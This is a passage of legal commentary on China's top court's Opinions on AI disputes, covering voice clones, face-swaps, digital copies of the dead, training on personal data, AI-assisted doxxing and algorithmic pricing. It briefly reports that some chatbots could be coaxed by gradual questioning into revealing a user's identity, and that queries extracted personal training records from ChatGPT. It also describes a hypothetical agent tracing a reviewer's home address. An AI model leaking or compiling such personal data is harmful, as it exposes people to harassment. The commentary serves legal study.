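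The result is generous to businesses that buy a cloned voice through normal commercial channels. Claimants can get compensation only from whoever made or licensed the clone, and they may get nothing if that company has closed or is abroad.

Nobody appealed the ruling. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* (2025) points out that the Supreme People's Court later named the ruling one of its own typical cases, which gives it more authority than most of the Beijing court's AI decisions.

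### A face-swap that removed the claimant's face

Liao, another claimant in the Beijing collection, posts short videos in an ancient Chinese style and has a large following. A company replaced Liao's face in a series of these videos with faces from other photographs and put the results into an app as face-swap templates for paying members. Liao sued over likeness and personal information.

A face-swap puts one person's face on another person's body, in that second person's scene. Liao had supplied the body and the scene. The court held that a likeness must identify a specific person. It centres on the face but can include distinctive body parts, a voice or highly recognisable movements. Only the makeup, hair, clothing, movement, lighting and editing remained from Liao's videos. The court thought viewers would identify somebody else, so it rejected the likeness claim.

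Liao won on personal information instead. The company had collected videos of Liao's face, and the face swap blended some of the original features and expressions with those in a new photograph. This was processing of personal information, and Liao had not consented. The company said that a third party supplied the face-swap technology, but that did not excuse it from liability. It had to apologise and pay compensation for distress.

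This second route can be easier for claimants because the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault. However, the Supreme People's Court has not adopted the ruling as a typical case, and another court could decide differently what counts as a likeness.

### What Article 4 requires for a likeness

Under the Supreme People's Court's published text, a person can sue when someone uses AI to process their name or likeness without consent, generates a digital figure that others can recognise as that person, and uses or publishes it. The rule applies "except where the law provides otherwise".

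Yin's case suggests that judges will read consent narrowly, since permission to record did not include permission to clone. Many performers have signed contracts that hand over all rights in a performance without mentioning AI. Article 1021 of the Civil Code requires courts to resolve doubts about a likeness licence in favour of the person depicted, and Article 1023 extends the protection of likenesses to voices. Performers with such contracts therefore have a good argument that they did not agree to cloning, but a clause that expressly permits AI synthesis would probably defeat the claim. Separate rules require AI-generated videos to be labelled, but a label does not replace consent.

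Whether a person is recognisable in an image depends on who sees it. In another of the Beijing cases, Cheng and Sun were in the same WeChat photography group. Sun used an AI tool to turn Cheng's profile picture into an anime-style figure with an exposed chest, then posted it to the group. A stranger might not have recognised Cheng, but the face shape, pose and styling matched the profile picture, and the court found that group members could identify Cheng from the image and the conversation around it.

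So the court's test was recognition by a single chat group in Cheng's case and by the general public in Liao's. Liao's regular followers might well have recognised the costumes and routines even with a different face. Article 4 does not specify whose recognition counts. The chat-group test seems better for a private individual, because the people whose opinion matters most already know the victim.

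The likeness rule in Article 4 requires use or publication, so it is narrower than Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which also forbids making someone's likeness without consent. Xinhua, however, summarises the Opinions as a ban on creating or distributing recognisable replicas. Suppose a man makes a face-swapped nude of a former partner and keeps it on his phone without showing it to anyone. Article 4 gives her little protection, but she could still rely on Article 1019, since the Opinions cannot take away a right that a statute gives her.

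After Cheng objected several times, Sun sent more pictures by private message, showing the figure bare-chested with wooden legs or a third arm. The court held that these later pictures humiliated Cheng and infringed the "general personality right", under which the Civil Code protects personal freedom and dignity beyond the specific rights it names. Sun had to apologise publicly and pay for the distress caused by both sets of pictures.

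The same general right mattered in a case about virtual companions. A bookkeeping app let users create an "AI companion", choose its name and picture, and decide whether it was a partner, a sibling or a parent. Many users based theirs on a public figure surnamed He and uploaded photographs. The company's software sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. It also gathered material that users supplied to "train" the character, then sent picture stickers of He and flirtatious lines during conversations.

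Article 4 would easily cover the unauthorised name and pictures. It has no specific rule on simulated intimacy, which the court treated as an infringement of He's dignity and freedom. The court held the company liable as a content provider rather than a neutral host, because its rules and algorithms had encouraged users to build the character and had supplied the app's main feature. This put it in a weaker position than a provider that has to act only after notice. The court ordered a public apology and damages for distress and financial loss. The company appealed, then withdrew. The Supreme People's Court also adopted this ruling as a typical case.

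### What counts as cloning a voice

A voice claim under Article 4 requires that someone used a person's voice as training material without consent and imitated its timbre, intonation and pronunciation to generate a recognisable synthetic voice. Yin's case would meet each of these requirements. Unlike the likeness rule, this one does not mention use or publication, so a company may be liable for building a clone even before releasing it.

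The reference to training may cause trouble because some newer systems can copy a voice without being trained on it. The software company in Yin's case built a product from a recording, but these systems use a general model, trained on other speakers, and a short sample supplied by the user. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, a few photographs and some tens of seconds of audio are enough to make a convincing digital double. A defendant could argue that such a sample was an input, not training data. This would be a poor reason to reject a claim, because the listener hears the same voice and the speaker suffers the same harm. A judge who took the wording literally could still protect the speaker under Article 1023 of the Code.

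A synthetic voice designed from a written description, such as "a husky woman in her fifties", is a harder case. It may happen to sound like a particular singer even though the person who designed it never gave the system any of her recordings. If the model's developer had trained it on thousands of songs, including hers, she would have to show that this contributed to the resemblance, but only the developer is likely to have the training records she would need.

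### When the copy speaks or misbehaves

A copy can also infringe reputation. Article 4 applies when someone makes a recognisable digital figure or voice behave improperly or spread falsehoods, and this lowers the standing of the person copied "or another person". Suppose a man clones a doctor's voice and makes it falsely accuse a rival clinic's surgeon of operating while drunk. The surgeon can sue, and so can the doctor if colleagues think less of the doctor for apparently making the accusation.

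Consent to the copy is not a defence to this claim. If a presenter licenses a digital double to a television station to read the news and the station makes it shout abuse at a guest, the presenter can still sue for loss of reputation.

Cheng's group pictures meet this test because they drew crude comments from the members. Yin's case does not, at least on the published facts. The software company took Yin's voice, but Yin did not complain that the voice was made to say anything discreditable. When cloned celebrities are used to sell goods, the buyers may also have claims under consumer law.

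### Lookalikes, parody and news

People's Daily's *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026) describes a short serial drama in which an AI-swapped face closely resembled a well-known actor's. The actor sued the producer and the company that showed the drama. The court held that makers of such dramas cannot use "technical coincidence" as an excuse for infringing others' rights, and ordered a written apology and compensation.

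This is a sensible result when the face is famous, because the producer and the broadcaster can see the resemblance. Coincidence is more believable when the person is unknown. An image generator might produce a face that closely resembles a shop assistant in Chengdu whom nobody on the production has met. Article 4 applies only if someone has processed her likeness, and she would also have to prove fault. She would probably lose, at least for the period before she complained. In practice, the rule protects famous people from lookalikes better than it protects unknown people, who may find a lookalike just as unpleasant.

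Article 4 has no exception for parody. Article 1020 of the Civil Code lists the reasonable uses of a likeness that need no consent, such as private study, unavoidable use in news reporting and other acts in the public interest. Parody is not on the list, and Article 1019 forbids defacing someone's likeness or forging it by technical means. A comedian who puts an official's cloned face into a sketch would therefore have to argue that the sketch served the public interest. Cheng's case offers little guidance because the pictures had no satirical point.

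News organisations are in a better position. A newspaper that prints a still from a fake video to report that the video is fake can hardly tell the story without it. The exception helps a broadcaster much less if it has only the text of a minister's speech and generates a clone to read it aloud. The clone was avoidable because the broadcaster could have put the words on the screen.

### Who can object to a copy of the dead

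*AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界* (2026), a commentary from the workers' news site 中工网, describes how Xue Hanlin, who studies AI at Peking University, took a little over three hours to build an AI agent of his father, who had died five years earlier. Xue's account of it on social media drew a large response.

In Chinese law a person's capacity to hold rights ends at death, so lawyers refer to the "personality interests" of the dead rather than their rights. The Civil Code lets relatives defend these interests. People's Court Daily reports that the judicial committee asked for a rule on digital copies of the dead because "AI resurrection" was being widely discussed and the rule would protect personality interests more fully.

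The new passage lets relatives sue if someone makes or uses a digital figure of a dead person without authorisation and so infringes the dead person's name, likeness or reputation. The list is open-ended, so a court could add a cloned voice. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* tells English readers that "surviving relatives" can seek damages, but not every relative can. Article 994 of the Code sets an order:

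1. The spouse, children and parents can sue, and none of them ranks above the others.
2. Other close relatives can sue only if the dead person has no spouse or children and both parents have died. Article 1045 defines these relatives as siblings, grandparents and grandchildren.

If a stranger releases a new song in a dead singer's cloned voice and the widow likes it, the singer's brother has no claim. An unmarried partner never has a claim. Once all the close relatives have died, nobody can bring a private claim, although prosecutors can act to protect people whom the state honours as heroes and martyrs.

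Article 4 does not say who can authorise a copy. If Xue's mother had objected to the agent, she and Xue would both have been in the first group, and Article 994 has no rule for relatives who disagree. The dead person's wishes seem the best place to start. A father who recorded hours of conversation to make the copy has made his wishes fairly clear, but most people leave no instructions. Without them, a court might reasonably treat a private memorial more leniently than a commercial product.

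Family permission may not always be enough, because Article 4 also forbids uses of a living or dead person's name or likeness that offend "public order and good morals". For example, a family might hire a company to imitate a dead man's face and voice in video calls to his elderly mother, so that she never learns of his death. A judge could find this deception unacceptable even if the family meant well.

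### Stopping a fake before trial

Yin could wait for a judgment because much of the loss was an unpaid fee, but a sexual deepfake can do most of its damage within days. Liu reports the court's view that such AI infringements are cheap to commit, spread quickly and are hard to reverse, so a lawsuit often comes too late. People's Court Daily adds that victims struggle to gather evidence, find nowhere to complain and face high legal costs.

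Article 8 applies the personality-rights injunction in Article 997 of the Civil Code to AI. The applicant needs evidence that someone is unlawfully infringing a personality right or is about to do so, and must show that the harm will be hard to repair unless the court acts promptly.

Si Yanli of the court's Research Office gave the example of a sexual rumour created by swapping the victim's face into an image or video. Suppose the victim is a teacher and the clip is circulating in a parents' chat group. She should bring the clip, the photograph her face was taken from, and screen recordings that show the account, the time and the messages forwarding the clip. The photograph helps prove that the clip is fake, and the forwarded messages show that the harm is continuing. She can argue that the harm is hard to repair because parents who have seen the clip may never hear that a court found it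 false. Yin would have found this part of the test harder to meet, since money can largely make up for an unpaid fee.

As Liu recounts, the court can then make orders against three kinds of respondent:

- It can order the user who posted the clip to stop.
- It can order the online platform to take "necessary measures" promptly. These would normally include removing the clip and blocking new copies.
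- It can give the same instruction to the provider of the AI service, which could disable a face-swap template or block the prompts that produce the images.

The power to make orders against companies may prove the most useful part, because the teacher may not know who runs an anonymous account but does know which app carries the clip. The legal basis for such orders is less secure, since Article 997 provides only for ordering the infringer to stop. A platform that had done nothing wrong could object that the statute does not cover it. The teacher's best reply is the notice rule in Article 1195.

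Even with an injunction, she would have to sue for an apology and damages. But Article 997 does not make the injunction itself depend on a lawsuit. This is an advantage over ordinary pre-trial relief under the Civil Procedure Law, where the applicant must provide security and sue within 30 days to keep the order in force.

Courts seem to have used these injunctions less than the Supreme People's Court would like. Article 997 took effect in January 2021. MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025) reported that more than four years later the court's vice-president, He Xiaorong, was still announcing plans to step up enforcement, particularly against online abuse and false accusations. None of the eight case summaries in the Beijing collection mentions such an injunction. One seems well suited to Cheng's case, since Sun kept sending pictures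 after repeated objections, but the published account describes only the final judgment.

Part of the difficulty may be that Article 997 sets no deadline for a decision and does not specify whether the judge must hear the other side or how long an order lasts. The Anti-Domestic Violence Law, by contrast, gives a court 72 hours to decide on a protection order, or 24 in an emergency. A similar deadline would help victims of sexual fakes but would also make mistakes more likely. Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake, and a judge who hears only that person's account might order a platform to remove accurate evidence of misconduct.

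## Personal data in model training and in AI-assisted doxxing

The face-swap company needed consent to process the face in Liao's videos even though Liao had published them. Article 6 of the Opinions is more lenient toward developers of large AI models, who collect public material on a far bigger scale. They can generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused, but they need consent if the processing significantly affects that person. Article 5 covers people who use AI for doxxing (in Chinese *kaihe*, "opening the box"), which means digging up and exposing someone's private life.

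### One profile among ten million

Suppose a developer copies ten million public profiles from a social network in January 2027 and trains a chatbot on them. One profile belongs to Lin, an accountant in Wuhan, and lists her name, employer and career history. In March a friend shows her that the chatbot can reproduce her CV. Lin writes to the developer to object, then sues.

The judge would first check that the information was lawfully public. Article 6 covers what people disclose themselves and what others have lawfully disclosed about them. Lin's profile is in the first group. Court judgments and company registers are in the second, which is very large. Wang Huawei (2022) notes in *已公开个人信息的刑法保护* that the national judgments website alone had published more than a hundred million documents. If a former colleague had posted Lin's home address without permission, it would not be lawfully public,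 even though anyone could read it.

Privacy settings make this harder. In *“个人信息已公开”作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用*, the civil-law scholar Ning Yuan (2022) argues that information is public only if an unlimited range of people can obtain it, whatever the privacy setting. A post that only Lin's friends can see would not be public under that test. *论相对公开个人信息的合理使用*, an article on "relatively public" information, argues that most disclosure is limited by its context. It cites a 2020 case in which the Beijing Internet Court held that the short-video app Douyin had infringed a man's rights in his personal information by taking his name and phone number from other users' contact lists and keeping them before he joined.

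A judge applying Article 6 can use both views, starting with Ning's simpler test to decide whether the profile was public and then considering the profile's context when deciding whether the use was reasonable.

### What a reasonable scope includes

The phrase "reasonable scope" comes from Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which sets conditions for processing public information of any kind. Article 6 of the Opinions applies those conditions to model training. People's Court Daily reports that judges had long found the phrase difficult to apply. One member of the judicial committee wanted clearer working rules that would make AI companies and courts more careful with personal data.

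Article 6 therefore lists what judges should weigh, starting with whether the processing was necessary and appropriate for what the model does. Training a general chatbot on accountants' descriptions of their careers may improve it, but the training hardly requires Lin's name. If the developer could have removed names cheaply, it will struggle to show that keeping them was necessary. A recruitment model that ranks named candidates needs the name more, but its ranking could also keep Lin from getting a job.

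Judges also consider the type of information, how sensitive it is and how its use could affect the person. Lin's job history is among the less risky kinds to use. The intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) writes in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* that developers can usually use names, published CVs and public comments without asking each person.

The last factor is the context in which Lin published the profile and the uses she could reasonably have expected. The drafters' article on "understanding and application" appeared online the same day as the Opinions, according to *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai. In the article, the drafters give the example of a platform that trains AI on users' posts after promising not to, which has probably gone beyond a reasonable scope. You Yunting infers that a platform that announces such training stays within a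 reasonable scope, but this inference is fairly weak. A line in a long user agreement is poor evidence of what Lin expected, and she has no agreement at all with an outside developer that copied her profile.

Older posts are a bigger problem for developers. Someone who wrote a blog in 2012 could not have expected a language model to learn from it, so a strict reading of this factor would exclude much of the web. Zhang Xinbao (2024), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* that courts should interpret the purpose of disclosure generously enough to allow training. Ning accepts that a company may profit from public information, but requires its purpose to be objectively consistent with the purpose of disclosure. The Opinions are closer to Zhang's view, because Article 6 starts from the position that such training is generally lawful. The drafters thought that requiring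 everyone's consent would create enormous technical and commercial obstacles. Lin would probably lose on reasonable scope if the developer used only her CV.

### How to refuse training nobody has told you about

Lin's letter in March is an express refusal. Article 6 does not specify how a refusal affects training that has already happened. The most natural reading is that the January training remains lawful but the developer must leave her data out of the next model. Her position would be stronger if her profile had said "no AI training" before the developer copied it. The article does not require a refusal to take a particular form, although a developer could argue that its software could not reliably recognise one.

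Liu Xiaochun (2022), in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构*, writes that Chinese law reduces a person's control over public information to a right to opt out. Liu would add exceptions to that right, and Ning suggests one for information that the law requires to be public. For example, a company director could not refuse a use of their information if refusing would defeat the purpose of the company register. That exception should seldom help an AI developer, since the register was not set up for AI training.

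An opt-out is of little use to people who do not know about the training, and Lin learned of it by chance. Wang Wanqing (2026) proposes in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* that developers disclose their training data once a model is on the market, so that people can object. Article 6 does not require this. Article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets Lin ask a company what information it holds about her, and she can sue if it refuses to answer, but she would have to guess which companies to ask.

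Zhao points out that a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence of where its training data came from. Article 6 has no equivalent rule, so a novelist may find it easier than Lin to discover what data a developer used.

Opting out of model training can be difficult even when people know a company is collecting their data. Southern Metropolis Daily's *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？* (2026) tested several Chinese chatbot apps at the end of May. Doubao and DeepSeek trained on users' input by default but had a switch to turn this off. Qianwen's users had to contact the company to opt out, while Kimi and Wenxin offered no way to refuse. Yuanbao did not train on users' input unless they turned the feature on.

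Private chats are not public information, so these companies cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6. The newspaper quotes China's interim rules on generative AI as requiring consent to train on personal information. The full rule also allows training on any other basis that a statute provides, so it does not prevent training on public profiles.

### A health post and a child's photograph

Suppose Lin also wrote a public post about her depression treatment to encourage others to seek help. Health information is "sensitive" under Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law, so a company needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards to process it. Article 29 also requires separate consent, which means the person agrees to this particular use rather than just accepting general terms.

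According to You Yunting's summary, the drafters want developers to take more care with public information about people's faces, health and movements, and want judges to assess the risk case by case to respect the person's real wishes. You Yunting thinks the drafters hoped to permit some training on such data but could not say so openly because the statute requires separate consent.

The statute is slightly more favorable to developers than this suggests, because Article 13 removes the need for consent when a company processes public information within a reasonable scope, even where another article would require it. A developer could argue that this exemption covers separate consent too. But Article 27 still requires consent if the effect on the person is significant, and the effect on Lin could be significant because her employer could learn about her depression by asking the chatbot. Ning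 likewise argues that high-risk processing is never exempt from consent. Lin should therefore win her claim over the health post, at least if the developer left it connected to her name.

Removing the name would help the developer, though perhaps not for long. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, warned at a forum in Jinan in September 2026 that methods for re-identifying people keep raising the standard for anonymous data. China Youth Daily's *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* (2026) reports that Gai Weilin, an executive at a communications technology company, told the same forum that developers could not realistically ask everyone on the web for consent, let alone separate consent. That is a good reason not to contact millions of people, but it does not prevent a developer from filtering out posts about named people's illnesses.

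The question of Lin's holiday photograph of her six-year-old son is easier to decide. All personal information about a child under 14 is sensitive, and Article 31 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a parent's consent. Making the picture public does not count as consent to train a model on her son's face, so the developer should have left it out of the training data.

A photograph of Lin herself would be a harder case. You Yunting describes two readings of the statute. Under the first, every face is biometric information and needs separate consent. Under the second, an ordinary snapshot is not sensitive unless someone uses it to identify the person or in a way that could harm their dignity. Under the second reading, a developer could use Lin's picture to teach a model what faces look like, but not to make new pictures of Lin.

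You doubts that developers keep these uses apart, citing a leading Chinese video model that generated Hollywood stars on its first day but blocked such requests on the second, after film companies protested. The block limited what users could obtain, but the model could presumably still produce the faces.

### When the developer must prove that it was careful

If Lin sues over the health post, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that the developer was at fault, so she would not have to explain how its filter let the post through. She would still have to prove that the developer used the post, that this infringed her rights and that she suffered harm. The developer would then need to produce evidence of care, such as records of its sources, tests of its filters and the risk assessment that the law requires before anyone processes sensitive information. Zhang Xinbao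 would let a company rebut the presumption by proving that it had met the regulators' requirements. This would give companies a clear standard to meet, but it could badly weaken the presumption if regulators mostly checked paperwork.

Article 6 also limits how often the presumption will matter. If the developer stayed within a reasonable scope, it did not infringe, and the court never reaches the question of fault. The Opinions do not specify who must prove that the scope was reasonable. The developer seems better placed to bear this burden, because it knows what it collected and why. Putting the burden on Lin would take away much of the advantage that Article 69 gives her.

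The presumption might also help people defamed by chatbots. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to avoid harming people through inaccurate information, so someone in Li Xiaoliang's position could add a personal-data claim and argue that the provider must disprove fault. A provider would object that this evades the notice procedure in Article 7. The Opinions do not address the overlap.

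Even a successful claim may bring Lin little money. Damages under Article 69 depend on the victim's loss or the company's gain, and a judge sets a suitable amount if neither is clear. A single profile adds almost nothing to the value of a model trained on ten million of them. Prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can sue when a company infringes many people's rights, and a developer would probably worry more about such a lawsuit than about Lin's.

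### Taking one person out of a trained model

Lin probably cares more about having her data removed than about money. The developer can easily delete her profile from its stored training data, but the model has no separate entry for her. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, and information from her profile may affect many of them.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the Jinan forum that a model may still reproduce personal information after the developer has removed the original data. Southern Metropolis Daily cites researchers who used particular queries to extract hundreds of real training records from ChatGPT, with names, phone numbers and email addresses.

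The surest remedy is to retrain the model without Lin's data, but this is extremely expensive for one CV. A developer can also try "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. This is cheaper, but it is hard to verify that the information is gone. The simplest option is to block answers about Lin. That leaves the information in the model and could make her disappear from the chatbot altogether, as Li complains he has from Baidu.

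If personal data is technically difficult to delete, Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. If running the model counts as processing Lin's data, a literal reading would require the developer to switch the model off. A judge seems very unlikely to order that over a CV that the developer used lawfully in January. The judge would more likely order the developer to delete the stored profile, leave Lin out of future training and block answers that disclose her details.

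The developer needed consent from the start for the health post and the child's photograph, so Lin would have a stronger argument for unlearning or retraining for these items, particularly if thousands of other people could make the same complaint. Article 6 sets out when training infringes someone's rights, but it does not mention remedies.

### Private facts from public traces

Suppose Lin posts a bad review of a restaurant. The owner gives an AI agent her username and asks where she lives. The agent finds the same username on a running app, identifies where her runs begin, and compares the streets there with the view in her photographs. It returns her address and the name of a clinic she visits every week. The owner posts both in a chat group, and strangers start phoning her at night.

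Under Article 5, a person infringes privacy if they use AI to track and analyse a particular individual's public information in order to pry, and obtain private information that way. Publishing that private information, or using it to disturb the individual's private life, is also an infringement. The owner has done all of this. Lin could have sued as soon as he had the address, if she had known.

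Article 5 expressly covers phone numbers, online accounts and social media, which largely defeats the owner's defence that everything came from public sources. In *被AI换脸、遭遇“网络开盒”怎么办？*, Lü Qian (2026) explains that AI can now quickly connect details that people once had to search for and compare by hand. Shao Hua of the video platform Kuaishou similarly warned the Jinan forum that models can infer sensitive facts from harmless fragments.

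Requiring a purpose to pry leaves room for legitimate research. A journalist who traces an official's undeclared houses through public records can argue that the aim was to expose corruption. The restaurant owner might say he only wanted to answer the review, but he did not need Lin's home address for that. Purpose may be harder to prove against someone who compiles a file and never publishes it.

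The company behind the AI agent may also become liable. Southern Metropolis Daily found that some mainstream models could be led to reveal a user's real identity through several rounds of gradual questioning. Article 7 covers privacy as well as reputation, so a provider that receives a valid notice from Lin must act promptly to stop its system from generating her address. She can also seek a court injunction under Article 8 to have the chat group's copy removed.

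Article 5 fits the existing trade in personal data less well. Lü describes an earlier Yicai investigation that found accounts on the messaging app Telegram offering more than 50 kinds of information about a person to anyone who paid enough. The information included identity documents, marriage records, border crossings, food-delivery addresses and financial records. Most of this could not have come from public posts.

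A customer who buys such a file may not have used AI or analysed any public information, so a victim would do better to rely on the Civil Code's general protection of privacy. Security specialists told Yicai that doxxing is hard to eliminate because so many people take part in the trade, and that organisations holding the data would have to spend heavily to protect it.

Doxxing can also be a crime. CCTV News's *涉“网络开盒”“人肉搜索”等 最高法明确裁判规则* (2026) reports that the Opinions confirm criminal liability for using AI to commit offences including infringing citizens' personal information. Chinese lawyers disagree about when this offence covers information that was already public. Some ask whether the later use matches the purpose for which the information was disclosed. Wang Huawei considers that too hard to judge and would instead ask how openly accessible the information was. Under Wang's test, the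 restaurant owner might escape prosecution for collecting Lin's public running routes, even though he infringed her privacy. Someone who sold her border records could not use that argument.

### AI-assisted filming and eavesdropping

The rest of Article 5 covers the use of AI to film, spy on or listen in on someone's private spaces or activities, unless another law permits it or the person has clearly agreed. For example, a landlord infringes a tenant's privacy if he hides a camera in her bedroom and has AI pick out the clips in which she appears, even if he never shows them to anyone.

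This part of the article applies even if nobody meant to pry. A gym could therefore be liable if it installed an AI camera to detect accidents and carelessly pointed it into a changing room. A notice at the entrance would be a poor defence, because walking past a sign is not clear agreement to being filmed in a changing room.

Shared spaces are harder to judge. Suppose Lin's neighbour fits a doorbell camera with face recognition that records everyone who enters Lin's flat. The corridor is not Lin's private space, and the neighbour has a genuine interest in security. But over several months the camera could reveal when Lin is away, who visits her and who stays overnight. Lin could reasonably argue that these activities are private even though her visitors pass through a shared corridor.

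## Algorithmic price discrimination and fake celebrity sellers

Companies can also use personal data to decide what to charge. Chinese shoppers call one form of this *shashu*, or "fleecing the regulars", because loyal customers see higher prices than newcomers. Under the Opinions, a business is liable if it uses an algorithm to impose unreasonable price differences and someone suffers harm. Buyers can also claim punitive damages, a payment on top of their loss, from sellers who commit fraud by using AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Liu reports that Zhou Jiahai introduced both rules by saying that the law could not expect every shopper to have a sharp eye for tricks.

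### A diamond member's hotel room

In July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu booked a hotel room through Ctrip, a large Chinese travel site where she was a "diamond" member entitled to discounts. According to press reports at the time, she paid 2,889 yuan and found when she checked out that the hotel's own price was 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip told her it was only a platform and refunded part of the difference.

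Hu sued in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province. In 2021 the district court found that Ctrip had promised members favourable prices but had shown her one about twice the real rate, which amounted to false advertising and price fraud. It ordered Ctrip to pay three times the overcharge of 1,511.37 yuan, plus an unrefunded 243.37 yuan, for a total of 4,777.48 yuan. Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law sets compensation at three times the price of the goods or service, so Hu could argue for three times the full 2,889 yuan.

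Hu won because Ctrip had misled her about the price. She compared Ctrip's price with the hotel's and did not have to show that any other Ctrip customer had paid less, so the ruling is a weak precedent against price discrimination. *算法孿生*, an article from the University of Hong Kong's business school, nevertheless presents it as a success against the practice.

### Forty-eight test rides

*科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook from the Beijing authorities, describes a ride-hailing passenger in Beijing who tried to prove discrimination directly by using three accounts registered under the same real name. For the same trip, one account showed much lower prices, another showed a shorter wait, and the app recommended different services to each. The passenger simulated 48 bookings on the same route while a notary recorded them, then sued under the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids a dominant company from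 treating equivalent customers differently without good reason.

The company's records showed that the account with the lower price was new and had qualified for a first-ride coupon. The trial court dismissed the claim because the passenger had not proved any restriction of competition. The appeal court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that even if the company was dominant, a limited-time coupon for a new user was a legitimate reason for a lower price. The judges attributed the small differences in waiting time to traffic and thought the passenger still had a real choice of services.

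The appeal judges also suggested that the passenger try a claim under the Consumer Rights Protection Law and the E-commerce Law. A consumer claim does not require proof that the company dominates its market. Neither does the pricing rule in the Opinions, though the new-user coupon would probably still have been a good defence.

### What the pricing rule requires

Suppose Wu has booked hotels through the same travel app for years. In March 2027 the app offers her a room for 600 yuan, while her colleague, also an existing customer, is offered the same room for 480 yuan at the same moment. Wu pays and later sues. CCTV's summary of the Opinions sets out what she must prove.

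The two prices should be for **the same goods or service**, so the room, the night and the cancellation terms should all match. If her colleague's booking was non-refundable, it was a different product. Ride-hailing prices are harder to compare because traffic may have changed by the time of a request made ten minutes later.

**Use of an algorithm by the business.** The rule does not cover a receptionist who gives a friend a discount. It clearly covers the app's pricing system, but the company may reply that the hotel chose both prices. Whether that reply holds depends on the facts. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, cites a guesthouse owner with more than ten brands who says that Ctrip sets or changes their prices.

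The rule covers **an unreasonable difference in price or other terms**. "Other terms" could include waiting times, delivery fees or the right to cancel. This part of the rule is the most open to interpretation, and most disputes will probably be about it.

**Infringement of a lawful right.** People's Court Daily refers to consumers' rights to fair trade and to information. The rule protects "others", not only consumers, so a small company that overpays for office software could argue that it is covered.

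**Resulting harm.** Wu lost 120 yuan. If she had noticed the difference and booked elsewhere for 480 yuan, she would have had little to claim. The Beijing passenger could also have had trouble proving harm, since a simulated booking shows a price difference but not that anyone paid the higher price.

### Which differences can a business justify?

The Opinions do not list acceptable reasons for charging customers different prices. Antitrust rules accept reasonable offers for a new user's first transaction, and China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms also accept random offers made under fair and non-discriminatory rules. A judge in a consumer case could use both as guidance.

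| Practice | Easier to justify | Harder to justify |
|---|---|---|
| New-customer discount | A coupon for the first order, valid for a short time | A "new customer" price that nearly everyone except regulars can get |
| Surge pricing | Everyone in the area pays more in a rainstorm | The increase is larger for people who seldom compare prices |
| Loyalty tiers | Published discounts for frequent buyers | Top-tier members pay more than other customers |
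| Personalised coupons | Random coupons, or a discount open to all students | The system withholds coupons from people it expects to buy anyway |

New-customer discounts are common and easy to understand, but a company can misuse them. In their casebook commentary on the Beijing case, lawyers warn that a test based only on whether someone has ordered before could hide lasting discrimination against regular customers. They also point out that the appeal court's ruling on new users justified only a difference in price, so a company that makes its regular customers wait longer needs another justification.

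Britain's financial regulator goes further for home and motor insurance. According to the Hong Kong article, it has banned insurers since 2022 from quoting renewing customers more than new ones. China has no such ban across the economy, and a Chinese insurer could still defend a modest first-year discount.

Personalised coupons are the hardest case because they let a company show everyone the same list price and still charge them different amounts. *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu, 2025) describes shops that exclude regular customers from promotions or stop them from buying discounted goods. A judge should compare what people pay after coupons, because a rule that covered only list prices would be very easy to avoid.

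There is an economic case for tolerating some price discrimination. Jiao Haitao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, argues that personalised prices may let some people buy a product they could not otherwise afford, even as others pay more. The Hong Kong researchers warn that forcing companies to charge everyone the same could help their pricing algorithms settle on a high common price without any agreement between the companies. These are good arguments against banning all price differences, which the Opinions do not do, but they do not justify hiding the differences. Jiao also wants personalised pricing to be transparent and consumers to be able to opt out.

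### Proving what somebody else paid

Wu knows her colleague's price only by chance. Most customers never see the prices other people are shown, and Wen and Zhu write that consumers very rarely win these cases.

The Opinions do not change the burden of proof. The Chinese text refers only to "unreasonable" differences and does not specify who must prove that they are unreasonable. Under the ordinary rule in Article 3, Wu also has to show fault. Xinhua's English report describes differences "without reasonable justification", which might suggest that the company must justify its prices, but that wording is not in the Chinese text.

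Wu would do better to add a claim under the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 24 forbids companies that use personal data to make automated decisions from imposing unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The presumption of fault in Article 69 would then apply, though she would still have to prove that the company treated her differently and that she lost money. The claim works only if the price depended on her personal data rather than, say, the number of empty rooms.

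The Beijing passenger's tests were careful, but one of the accounts was new, which gave the company its defence. Wu should compare two accounts that have both bought before, search on both at the same moment, record both screens, repeat the test on several days and complete at least one purchase. She can then ask the court to order the company to produce its pricing records. If it refuses without good reason, Chinese procedure allows the judge to accept what she says the records contain.

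Wu could also request her own data before suing, though this can be slow. The casebook describes a user who asked a video platform for his viewing history and waited 107 days for part of it. The courts did not find the delay unlawful, because the statute sets no precise deadline, but the appeal court criticised the platform's mechanical replies and made it pay the 300-yuan court fee. Wu would learn how the company had classified her, but even a prompt answer would not include her colleague's price.

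This effort is out of proportion to 120 yuan. The lawyers in the Beijing case suggest that once a consumer has produced initial evidence of unfair treatment, the platform should have to show that its algorithm was fair. That seems right, since only the platform can see how it sets prices. The Court could easily have added this rule to the Opinions, which already call for evidence from AI developers in copyright cases.

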